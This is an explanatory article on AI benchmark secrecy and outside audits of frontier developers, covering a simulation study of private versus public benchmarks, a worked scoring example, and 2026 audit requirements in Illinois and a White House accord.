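Dave and colleagues studied this problem of secrecy with a simulation in which six developers decided how to spend their budgets over 40 monthly rounds, in response to benchmark scores, customers, funders, a regulator and the media. The researchers compared public benchmarks with ones that kept some content private, and measured the gap between each benchmark's score and how well the model served the users whose needs it most closely matched. Private content narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

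Keeping test questions secret can make a score less useful. Suppose a model scores 90 for reasoning and 50 for safety, and users care equally about both, so its value to them is 70. A public test that weights the two equally also gives it 70. If a test with private questions puts 80% of the weight on reasoning, the score rises to 82, although the model is no better for its users. Outsiders can't easily see this error because the questions are secret, but an auditor with access to them could.

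Dave and colleagues offer their results as hypotheses about the real world, and they didn't simulate audits of evaluators. They do point to clinical trials and aviation as fields where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports make information more reliable than private incentives would. AI evaluators could adopt incident reports without waiting for a law. An evaluator that finds a faulty judge or a contaminated test could tell other evaluators, which may be using the same one.

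### Audits by law and by pledge

Governments have begun to ask for outside audits, but mainly of AI developers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary but has an earlier deadline. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

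Neither measure appears to provide for checks on the quality of the auditors' work. The Illinois law requires developers to get an audit, and the standards due in January cover the companies' controls, not the auditors who examine those controls. A developer that must hire an auditor but can choose which one has some reason to prefer one that finds little.

The supply of evaluators is a more immediate problem. If each of the six companies wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people between them, about as many as METR employs. They could fill the places faster by hiring consultants with less experience of testing frontier models. Without accreditation or inspections, the public would have no easy way to tell the difference. Illinois has until 2028 to set requirements for its auditors, and it could start with ones that are easy to check, such as whether an auditor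 discloses its income from developers, keeps its records for inspection and lets a second evaluator repeat part of its work.
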